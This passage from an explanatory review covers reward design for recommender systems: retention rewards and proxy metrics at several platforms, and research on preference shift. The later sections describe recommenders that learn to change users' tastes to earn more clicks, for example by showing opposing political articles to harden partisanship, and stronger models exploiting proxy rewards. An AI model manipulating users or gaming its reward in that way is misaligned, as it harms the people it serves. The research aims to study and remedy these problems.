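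Many participants who preferred their original feed found the new one too narrow or "extremely repetitive". Adding requirements can also reduce the number of posts that meet the main one. A participant who wanted posts about *Star Wars* got more of them from the simple description, because few posts met all the conditions in the longer one. Both feeds came from stated preferences and people saw them only once, so the study doesn't show whether they would choose either over an engagement-ranked feed for daily use.

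Users can also say which values they want to see. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, use 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a slider for each value from −1 (less) to 1 (more), and the system ranks posts by:

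score = the sum, over all values, of slider setting × strength of the value in the post

If caring has a weight of 1 and wealth has a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4 points.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise the result, using posts from their own feeds on X. When the system ranked by one of a person's most important values, the 141 participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves and picked the right feed in 63.4% of trials. Those who moved one slider did better (72.6%) than those who moved more (61.5%).

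The studies didn't measure which feed people would rather use, and people can recognise a feed without preferring it. The order of posts in the value-ranked feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. The result is consistent with that, but shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero, so we can't infer from it that engagement and values conflict. A more informative finding is that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in the engagement feeds, while values concerned with other people appeared much less strongly.

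### Clicks that contradict stated preferences

Some of these methods assume that people's stated wishes differ from their behaviour in a way worth correcting. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) looked for this difference among American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins between them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed.

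The participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage with them significantly more. One said that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many similar posts. The study can't show how common this gap between coins and engagement is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded those who didn't. Of the 38 people they checked, 34 qualified, but they only had to engage with low-quality news and then give that category no more than one coin. Dropouts and one further exclusion reduced the final sample to 20.

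In interviews, these 20 people chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. Most favoured trustworthy sources and a balance of views. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. But four participants produced feeds close to an engagement ranking. Two were deliberately thinking like a social media company, and the other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know which sources to trust. Even when users say they want quality, someone still has to judge which sources are reliable.

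Participants built a feed for a fictional person so that they would feel less pressure to give respectable answers. But this may also have led them to choose what they thought other people ought to read, which is easier than reading it every day themselves. Several of them described balance and accuracy as good for the user.

### Idealised answers and paternalism

When asked what they want to see, people often describe the person they would like to be. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, readers were less likely to choose the articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, although they felt better afterwards. A feed built entirely from such answers could match users' ideals and still go unread. Questions about a video someone has just watched are less prone to this problem than questions about an ideal feed, because the person is judging an experience instead of imagining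 one. People can still give answers that make them look good, particularly if they suspect that the platform is keeping a record.

Stated wishes are not always high-minded, either. In the Twitter audit, ranking by what people said they wanted reduced partisanship mainly by removing posts from the other political side. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that value sliders could have the same effect, and suggest limiting how far anyone can suppress a value. Wishes also change, and one of Kim's participants remarked that a person might feel liberal one day and something else the next. A platform that asked only once would soon have an outdated answer.

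Another objection, raised by the libertarian executive in the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, is that overruling people's choices is patronising. This objection is stronger when the survey answer is only a prediction. With a response rate of 2%, the satisfaction model predicts answers for people who never gave any, and engineers decide that a predicted satisfaction of 0.75 or less adds nothing to the reward.

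Ranking by engagement doesn't avoid this problem. If someone says a kind of video wastes their time and the platform keeps showing it because they keep watching, the company has also chosen which of their preferences to follow, and it has chosen the more profitable one. A user's clear statement deserves more weight than the company's guess about whether they want something. It makes sense to act first on people's answers in their own feeds, and to be more cautious with predictions of how everyone else would answer, as Meta is with its modest boosts.

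Giving users direct control would answer much of the objection, but only if they used it. Kim's participants asked for more control over their feeds, and one complained that platforms hide the tools in their settings. Popowski's interviews took longer than writing a description, and some people found the interviewer annoyingly slow. Most users will probably never complete such an interview, so the default reward will still determine what they see.

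## Rewards for whether users come back

Companies can ask people whether they intend to return, as Meta did, but they can also record whether people do return and reward the recommender for it. Retention looks like a better target than clicks because users choose with more information. A user clicks on a misleading thumbnail before seeing the video, but already knows what today's visit was like when deciding whether to open the app tomorrow. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can prolong a session, but only the reflective system 2 decides whether to start one. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They treat retention as a measure of people's active choice to use a service, and class clicks, likes and watch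 time as engagement.

### Why retention is hard to train on

Changes in how often people visit are rare and slow. In the Google paper *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed two million people who seldom used a very large platform. Five months later, only about 2.3% had become frequent users. Over a longer period of ten months, those who became frequent users took a median of 14 weeks. Some did so within a month, while others had many ups and downs first. A system that learned only from such changes would get about one success for every 43 people, typically more than three months after the first recommendations that might have contributed to it.

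Return visits within a day or a week are more common, but they are noisy. People use apps differently at weekends, and a big news story can bring them back regardless of what they saw last time. As with subscription renewals, nobody can tell which recommendation brought a particular person back. A system has to average over many users to learn which items tend to precede a return.

### Training on the time until the next visit

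Kuaishou nevertheless trained a policy on return visits. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a policy that chooses the weights of a ranking score instead of choosing videos. Each time a user requests more videos, it picks eight weights between 0 and 4, for predicted watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. When the user eventually comes back, the system records T, the time since the last request of the previous session, and the policy tries to minimise:

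total = T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Here T₁ is the gap after the present session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. The system discounts only between sessions, with a γ of 0.95, so the gap after the eleventh session still has a weight of 0.6. If it discounted at every request and each session had 20 requests, that weight would be about 0.00001, and gaps beyond the next few visits would have almost no effect on the policy.

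To reduce noise, Cai and colleagues divide each gap by a prediction of how long that user would stay away. They first find the time within which 60% of gaps end, say 20 hours. A model then estimates each user's chance of returning within 20 hours, and the predicted gap is 20 hours times the chance that the user doesn't. For a devoted user with a 90% chance of returning, the predicted gap is 2 hours, so an actual gap of 3 hours scores 1.5. For an occasional user with a 20% chance, the predicted gap is 16 hours, so an actual gap of 12 hours scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the system gets more credit for the occasional user's return than for the devoted user's. The method also caps the score at 3 and trains separate policies for very active and less active users so that the first group doesn't dominate.

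Delay is still a problem because the policy gets no information about T until the user returns, so the researchers added an immediate reward for watch time and interactions, plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

Kuaishou compared the policy with an automatic search for good ranking weights in a live test that lasted more than 100 days. The gains grew slowly for 80 days, then sharply until about day 100. By then people opened the app 0.45% more often, and daily active users had risen by 0.2%. Next-day retention was up by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The company considers a retention gain of 0.01% statistically significant on platforms of this size.

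This is good evidence that the whole system increased visits, but it doesn't show how much the return-time reward contributed, because the policy was also rewarded for watch time. A simulation built from public Kuaishou data gives limited evidence about that contribution. The average gap between visits was 2.04 days with the weight search, 1.96 days with a policy trained on return time alone, and 1.89 days with the full system.

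Minimising the gap between visits also favours short, frequent use. Someone who watches for an hour every evening stays away for 23 hours at a time. Someone who checks the app for four minutes in each of 15 waking hours spends the same total time on it, but usually stays away for less than an hour. The second pattern earns a much higher reward, though many people would call it a bad habit.

### What a long-term proxy must satisfy

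The alternative is to reward something that happens sooner and predicts that the user will return, such as a save or a finished film. Medical researchers developed the idea for trials in which the outcome that matters, such as survival, may take years to observe. They called the early measure a surrogate, which is another name for a long-term proxy.

Predicting the outcome is not enough. A change to the recommender must affect the later outcome only through the proxy. If it does, and nothing else drives both the proxy and the outcome, then:

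P(return | proxy, version) = P(return | proxy)

Among people with the same proxy value, those who had the new version are exactly as likely to return as those who had the old one.

Suppose a video service uses long sessions as its proxy, because 80% of people who have a long session return within a week, compared with 60% of everyone else. It then introduces autoplay, and the share of people with long sessions rises from 40% to 60%. The figures are invented:

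| | Old version | Autoplay, if the condition holds | Autoplay, if people resent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with long sessions | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Return after a long session | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Return after a short session | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Return overall | 68% | 72% | 63% |

The proxy predicts a gain of four percentage points in retention. But if autoplay keeps people up later than they wanted and some delete the app, the service loses five points. Autoplay has affected retention through something other than session length, so the old relationship between long sessions and return no longer holds.

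A proxy can also fail without any such side effect. Enthusiastic users save more items and return more often. If enthusiasm explains the whole correlation between saves and return visits, a larger "save" button will produce more saves but not more visits. No amount of ordinary log data can rule this out, because the logs don't show what the same people would have done with fewer saves.

In *Improve Your Next Experiment by Learning Better Proxy Metrics From Past Experiments* (2024), Netflix researchers Bibaut, Chou and colleagues propose using a company's old A/B tests to find short-term measures that tend to improve when long-term ones do. This is much better than correlating the behaviour of individuals, but the results can still mislead. Both measures in a test come from the same people, so a group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will seem to gain on both. When effects are small,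 this shared noise can make a useless proxy look reliable. A proxy that worked for past changes may also fail for a new kind of change, as session length would for autoplay if no earlier test had involved it.

### Google's search for surrogates

Google's 2022 study, an early attempt to choose such proxies systematically, compared infrequent users who became frequent with those who didn't. As people visited more often, they watched a wider range of topics but also concentrated on a few favourites. The share of their topics that they returned to repeatedly rose from 15% to 47%.

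A model that used behaviour in the first four weeks to predict who would become a frequent user had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Among people who had consumed similar numbers of items, the AUC was only 0.57 to 0.63, which means much of the model's accuracy came from differences in how active people already were. The diversity of topics and the time between visits to the home page remained useful signals in most of these groups.

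The researchers put each into the reward of a REINFORCE recommender. For diversity, they multiplied the usual reward by e^(5 × change in entropy), where entropy measures how evenly someone's viewing is spread across topics. Suppose a user recently watched six cookery videos and two about travel. A music video would raise the entropy from 0.56 to 0.85 and multiply its reward by about 4.2, whereas a seventh cookery video would multiply its reward by 0.85. For home-page visits, an item earned 11 times its usual reward if the user soon came back to the home page and found something else to watch properly.

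In live tests, both rewards increased how often people visited. The effect of the diversity reward grew during the experiment, and the home-page reward worked mainly on infrequent users. These tests are stronger evidence for the proxies than the earlier analysis, which had only found correlations. The home-page signal is not a very surprising proxy, though, because rewarding prompt visits to the home page is close to rewarding visits directly.

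### How Pinterest screened its signals

Wang and colleagues at Pinterest, where people browse and save images, published a more detailed version of this approach. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and counted a success if the person was then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were. They built roughly a thousand candidate signals from 174 measures of behaviour on the day between the two periods, and trained a model to predict success. It reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, which they considered good enough for choosing signals to test.

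Their main finding concerns exposure, the number of Pins a person sees. They measured each signal in two ways. One compared the day's activity with the person's own past activity, and the other compared the rate per Pin shown with the person's usual rate. Suppose someone normally sees 100 Pins a day and clicks on five, but on one day sees 400 and clicks on 12. The number of clicks has more than doubled, while the rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. The table shows whether each signal went with more or less later activity:

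| Behaviour | Compared with past activity | Compared with usual rate per Pin shown |
|---|---|---|
| Light activity across many categories | More | Less |
| Clicks on Pins | More | Less |
| Using many parts of the app | More | Less |
| Deep activity across many categories | More | More |
| Exploring related Pins | More | More |
| Saves | More | More |

Shallow browsing therefore looks like a good sign only because people who are about to become regulars see more Pins. Among people who see the same number of Pins, those who save are more likely to become regulars, while those who skim are less likely to. A designer who used raw click counts would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

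Dividing by exposure may overcorrect, however. People see more Pins partly because the recommendations are good, and the division removes that benefit along with the distortion. A negative sign in the last column shows that clicks grew more slowly than browsing, but it doesn't prove that causing an extra click would make anyone less likely to return.

Wang and colleagues support their choice of signals with a chain of further correlations. Someone who opens and saves a Pin in the home feed goes on to load an average of 7.8 more screens of Pins, compared with 4.45 for someone who has only arrived there. People also come back a median of 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Users' enthusiasm could explain each of these correlations, so the case for the rewards depends on the live tests.

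### Pinterest's three kinds of reward

The first kind of reward credits a Pin for what the user does later in the session. Each save, download or screenshot adds to the reward, discounted by a factor of γ for each step that separates it from the original recommendation. In a made-up example where γ is 0.8 and each action has a value of 1, a Pin that leads to a save at the first step and a download at the third gets a reward of 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. Opening further Pins adds nothing by itself, so the reward doesn't encourage aimless browsing.

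The second kind is the penalty for Pins that people open and leave almost at once. The third rewards new interests. The system represents a person's existing interests as clusters of embeddings, and if the person engages with a Pin that isn't close to any cluster, that example counts double in training.

Engineers add the first two to the ranking score as extra predictions and search for weights that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. They also rebuilt the software that calculates the rewards, which cut the time to try a new definition from about three weeks to two days.

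Tests on the home feed ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. The table separates "core" users, who visit regularly, from the rest. A session is "successful" if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or opening a Pin.

| Reward added | Successful sessions, core | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
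| Penalty for quick exits | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also increased successful sessions by 0.15% when Pinterest used it to rank related Pins and by 0.14% in notifications. It raised the share of searches that led to a significant action by 0.25%.

Most of these figures measure engagement, and a session can count as "successful" because someone opened a Pin they disliked. The direct evidence on retention is that weekly active users rose by about 0.1% with the deeper-session reward, both on the home feed and in notifications. That gain is meaningful for a mature service, but a month is short compared with the 14 weeks that Google's infrequent users typically took to change their habits.

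### A threshold that drove away occasional users

The penalty for quick exits failed on its first launch. Pinterest considered thresholds of half a second, one second and two seconds, and chose one second for all users. A threshold that was too short would catch too few exits to matter, while one that was too long would penalize Pins that people had looked at properly. Overall results on the home feed improved, but when Pinterest measured for longer, it found that engagement and retention were falling among less active users.

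Wang and colleagues found that a quick exit means different things for different users. Among core users, the chance of a useful later action, such as a save, rises sharply once they have looked at a Pin for about a second. Among other users, the rise comes at about half a second. If an occasional user closed a Pin after 0.7 seconds, the system treated the visit as a failure, although such visits often led to useful actions.

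The launch also violated the condition for a valid proxy. The new ranking sent more people from the home feed to related Pins but reduced their engagement in other parts of the app. Home-feed metrics didn't measure that loss, so they improved while some users gradually left.

For the second launch, the company kept one second for core users, used half a second for everyone else and searched again for the best weight. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16% and unsuccessful ones fell by 0.40%. Total time spent rose by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer Pins. This time, daily and weekly use rose in both groups. Because Pinterest changed both the weight and the thresholds, the test can't separate their effects. The right threshold also depends on where people are in the app. The company settled on two seconds for ranking related Pins, where people look at each one for longer.

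Another Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), uses the predicted chance that someone will save a Pin and later come back to it, which is a signal closer to retention.

### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix calls retention its "north star" but considers it impractical to optimise on its own. Pan and colleagues instead describe a proxy reward that combines a member's responses to a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. When any of this feedback is late or missing, Netflix predicts it.

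Suppose playing a series is worth 0.2, finishing it 0.5 and a thumbs-up 0.3. A member has watched two episodes, and models predict a 60% chance that they will finish and a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59, and the system can learn from it that day. The predictions depend on early behaviour, so they add no new information about the member, but Pan and colleagues argue that they make the reward easier to design, because people can more easily judge how much a thumbs-up should count than judge a complicated pattern of early viewing.

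Netflix refines this reward through repeated A/B tests. Engineers form a hypothesis about what satisfies members, change the reward, train a new policy and test it. They often find that a stronger model scores higher on the proxy reward offline but leaves long-term satisfaction flat or even lowers it in live tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since a stronger model is also better at exploiting the proxy's faults. Engineers then adjust the reward until the stronger model also does better with members. This works only if the live metric is trustworthy, and Netflix mainly uses retention.

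The company now uses such rewards in GenRec, a ranker it built on a large language model. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) describe how the model takes a member's viewing history as text and scores the whole catalogue at once. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each past engagement predicts that members will return, explore more of the catalogue or keep watching over time. Training multiplies each example's error by this estimate, so a film that tends to bring people back might count three times as much as one that doesn't. Other rewards change the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts to meet business goals, so the combined weight doesn't measure only members' satisfaction.

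Netflix tested GenRec on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. Netflix's core online metric rose by a relative 0.006% (for example, from 90% to 90.0054%), a statistically significant gain at Netflix's scale. The test compared the whole new ranker with the old one, and Li and colleagues report no separate test of the reward weighting, so the gain could have come entirely from the language model. In early experiments, reinforcement learning improved further on ordinary fine-tuning, but training with it cost too much.

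### Whether people who return are better off

The best evidence that retention tracks something of value comes from long experiments on content quality. Facebook removed some of its demotions of clickbait and ad-heavy pages for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality raise long-term retention.

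In both cases, a short test would have favoured the worse feed. This supports rewarding retention rather than clicks, but only if the company measures retention over months or years. Next-day return may have the same fault as clicks. The evidence is also mostly about material that nearly everybody dislikes after seeing it, so it is less informative about content that people enjoy and later regret.

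Retention doesn't reliably separate quality from engagement, either. Several platforms told the workshop that people with roughly chronological feeds return less often than people with the usual ranking, and that the difference lasts for months or years. The usual ranking includes quality signals as well as predicted engagement, so engagement may not explain the whole difference. But if retention measured utility well, such large differences in use should come with visible differences in how people feel, and researchers have rarely found any. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes seldom have a detectable effect on satisfaction with a platform, and typically move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with its "meaningful social interactions"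 ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. These surveys may be too blunt to detect real benefits, but they don't provide independent evidence that retention measures utility.

People might return out of habit or for lack of alternatives, without being better off. Both reasons matter most for the heaviest users. Kuaishou trains a separate policy for very active users because they come back quickly whatever it shows them. Their retention may hardly change if their feed gets worse, so the reward contains the least information about the people who spend the most time on the service.

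Much of what such a system learns therefore comes from occasional users, and it learns how to turn them into regular ones. Pinterest's screening counted a change from one active day a week to three as a success. That change may be good for someone who has just discovered a useful service, but it is a failure for someone who had deliberately limited their use, and the data look the same in both cases.

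For some services, a good recommendation removes the reason to return. A person who finds a job through a recommended advert stops looking at job adverts, so a system would retain more users by showing them jobs that are almost right.

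## When the system is rewarded for changing the user

A recommender rewarded for return visits can change people's habits, and one rewarded for clicks can change what they like. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system's own recommendations. A policy that maximises future reward can gain from such shifts if they make people easier to satisfy.

Suppose a user clicks on items of type A 30% of the time and on items of type B 10% of the time. After B has been shown five times, the user clicks on it 60% of the time. A policy that looks one step ahead always shows A, which gets 20 × 0.3 = 6 clicks over 20 showings. Always showing B gets (5 × 0.1) + (15 × 0.6) = 9.5 clicks, and its total passes A's at the ninth showing. If the series has no fixed end, always showing B gives a higher discounted total whenever the discount factor is above about 0.83 per showing.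 One of Kuaishou's models used 0.95.

The policy earns 9.5 clicks whether B is jazz, which can take a few listens to enjoy, or a channel about conspiracies.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms already change their users. Someone who clicks only on stories from one political side is easier to predict and serve than someone who switches between left-wing and right-wing stories. Russell says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to change people's preferences. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

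Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences if rewarded for it, but doubts that current systems do. He argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also points out that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can lead to many more clicks without changing what that person wants.

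Another objection is that many recommenders don't plan. A system trained only on the next click isn't rewarded for later ones, so in the example it would show A for ever. This objection has weakened as companies have adopted reinforcement learning. According to a comment under Freitas-Groff's post, Facebook had experimented with it for notifications. A system that doesn't plan can also change people by accident. If people come to like whatever they see, always showing A will strengthen their taste for A.

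### How retraining can select for influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that short-sighted training may not remove the incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. A recommender can do this by changing users' interests or by changing who uses the service. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, which makes the remaining audience easier to predict.

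They demonstrated the problem with a simple game. In each round, an agent either cooperates, which costs it half a point now but adds one point to its next round, or defects. Always cooperating earns 0 points a round, and always defecting earns −0.5. Agents trained only on the immediate reward learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then trained many of these agents in parallel, regularly replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that happened to cooperate scored well because of their own earlier choices, so they were more likely to be copied. With large populations, cooperation often spread, although each agent learned only from its immediate reward.

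Companies also select between systems by retraining their models and keeping the versions that win A/B tests. Suppose a faulty prediction makes one version show B to the user in the example. That version would lose a test lasting eight showings but win one lasting 20, by 9.5 clicks to 6. After the longer test, the company would launch a system that changes people's tastes, although neither the engineers nor the algorithm had planned it. Long tests are better at finding slow harms, such as the listeners Pandora lost, but they also allow more time for a preference shift to increase clicks.

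Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where seeing an article always made users more interested in its topic. Recommenders that went through the same copying process became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Better predictions caused some of the extra change, but among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with copying changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers had built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that copying can increase it.

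They also tried moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This "context swapping" greatly reduced the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Two simulations of far-sighted recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead. "User tampering" means manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to maximise long-term engagement. By their definition, a policy exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

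Their simulated system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. Some research suggests that exposure to opposing views can harden people's own, so in the simulation each article from the other side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The system had data only on how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not on the underlying probabilities.

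The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, and it learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists, whose tastes it could not change, what they already preferred. It used the same strategy with types of user that were not in the training data.

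A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the series, then recommended only articles from the source with the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm repeatedly learned to tamper even though a safer policy was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a platform might lose little by ruling tampering out. The simple rule still did some harm, since some of its random articles came from the opposing side.

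In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement from them. Users gradually adjusted their tastes to suit what they expected to see.

The researchers valued each policy's recommendations in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained "penalised" policies, whose reward was the sum of all three values:

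| Policy | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary far-sighted policy got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. It pushed most users towards the same small range of tastes. The short-sighted policy pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

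Neither simulation can show how common this behaviour is in practice. In both, the researchers gave the system a way to increase its reward by changing people, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that not every real setting will offer one.

### Whose preferences should count

Many preference shifts are welcome. People take courses and ask friends for music recommendations partly because they want their tastes to change. A designer who wants to prevent only the bad shifts has to decide which version of the user should judge them.

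In the opening example, always showing A is worth 6 clicks whichever tastes we use to value it. Always showing B is worth 9.5 clicks by the user's tastes at each moment, but only 20 × 0.1 = 2 by their original tastes and 20 × 0.6 = 12 by their final tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with an invented user, Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100, because Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories, and each later one scores 100. If each step is scored by Bob's tastes at the time, any policy that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning recommenders generally have this kind of objective, because each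 click reflects the user's tastes when they click.

Judging recommendations by Bob's original tastes would protect him only if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed them, the system would keep showing them, and if he changed his mind, it would try to convert him back. This standard can even favour changing someone. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

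The paper compares eight possible objectives:

| Which tastes count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Tastes at each moment | Changing the user can pay |
| Final tastes | Ignores what the user wanted before the system changed them |
| Original tastes | Can lock in old tastes, or change the user to serve an old wish |
| Tastes the user would have had without the system | Rules out help in developing better tastes, and can still favour unwanted influence |
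| Tastes at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Tastes now, counting only the next step | Can still favour harmful influence, and gives up planning |
| One set of tastes that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Every set of tastes the user could have, all of which must judge the policy at least as good as having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

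Carroll and colleagues conclude that every option either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first resolving the theoretical questions. But a designer can't avoid the choice by rewarding clicks, because rewarding clicks is itself the option in the table's first row.

### Three remedies and their costs

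The simplest remedy is a short horizon. In the opening example, a policy that plans no more than eight showings ahead gains nothing from B. But it can't learn that the first novel in a series makes the second worth recommending. A short horizon can even encourage harmful influence, as with clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the service less later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase the reward, but it also lets the system account for long-term harm.

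A second remedy is the penalty tested in the 2022 simulation. In the opening example, suppose the reward is the number of clicks plus ν (nu) times the value judged by the user's original tastes. Always showing A then earns 6 + 6ν and always showing B earns 9.5 + 2ν, so the policy shows A if ν is above 0.875. With ν that high, the policy shows A even if B is jazz and the user would have been glad to discover it.

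The penalty can also reduce engagement considerably. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in their simulation as slight, but the penalised far-sighted policy got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. It also got 7.5% less than the ordinary short-sighted policy, so a company choosing between those two for engagement alone would not plan ahead.

The designer also needs to predict how people's tastes will develop under a policy that nobody has used yet. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. It ranked the policies correctly but underestimated the harm from the far-sighted one. Measured by users' original tastes, that policy's recommendations had an estimated value of 1.28 but a true value of −0.08. With real users, nobody would know the true value. Their "natural" baseline, a feed of random items, is also questionable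 because it is not much like life without a recommender.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a third remedy, which is to give the system no credit for reward it gains by changing people's tastes. They call tastes a "delicate" part of the environment because it is hard to say what tastes should be and easy to do harm by manipulating them. The system calculates the reward from each possible action as if tastes would stay the same, or would change as they would have under some default, such as random recommendations.

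In the opening example, if the system calculates clicks with the user's tastes held constant, it gets 6 for always showing A and 2 for always showing B, so it shows A. If a friend then gets the user interested in B, the next calculation starts from the new tastes and the system shows B. A penalty based on the user's original tastes would still count against B.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. The method slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The drift continued because users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeated the same topics.

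The method is therefore safe only if tastes are fairly resistant to accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be resistant, because people already face pressure from many directions. They also describe a possible failure, in which the articles someone finds most interesting now are the ones that would radicalise them. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend those articles.

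Kasirzadeh and Evans also point out that a system that ignores changes in taste would poorly serve someone who became interested in politics on their own, but one that follows every change will also follow those it caused. Distinguishing the two kinds of change requires predicting how tastes would change without the system, and so far the simulations have tested such predictions only on invented users. For now, that makes short horizons the most practical of the three remedies, despite their faults.

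Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who limit the drift in their opinions by deliberately ignoring some recommendations. The platform would prefer them to be passive, because it benefits from their consumption.

### Evidence from real users

Most of the evidence from real users concerns political extremism on YouTube. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube's recommender promoted increasingly extreme videos to maximise engagement. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues set out to test whether users moved towards more extreme channels and whether recommendations steered them there. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) cites two studies, one based on the browsing histories of more than 300,000 people, in which a significant percentage of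 users moved from moderate to more extreme content. But people can also move towards extreme content without a recommender's influence.

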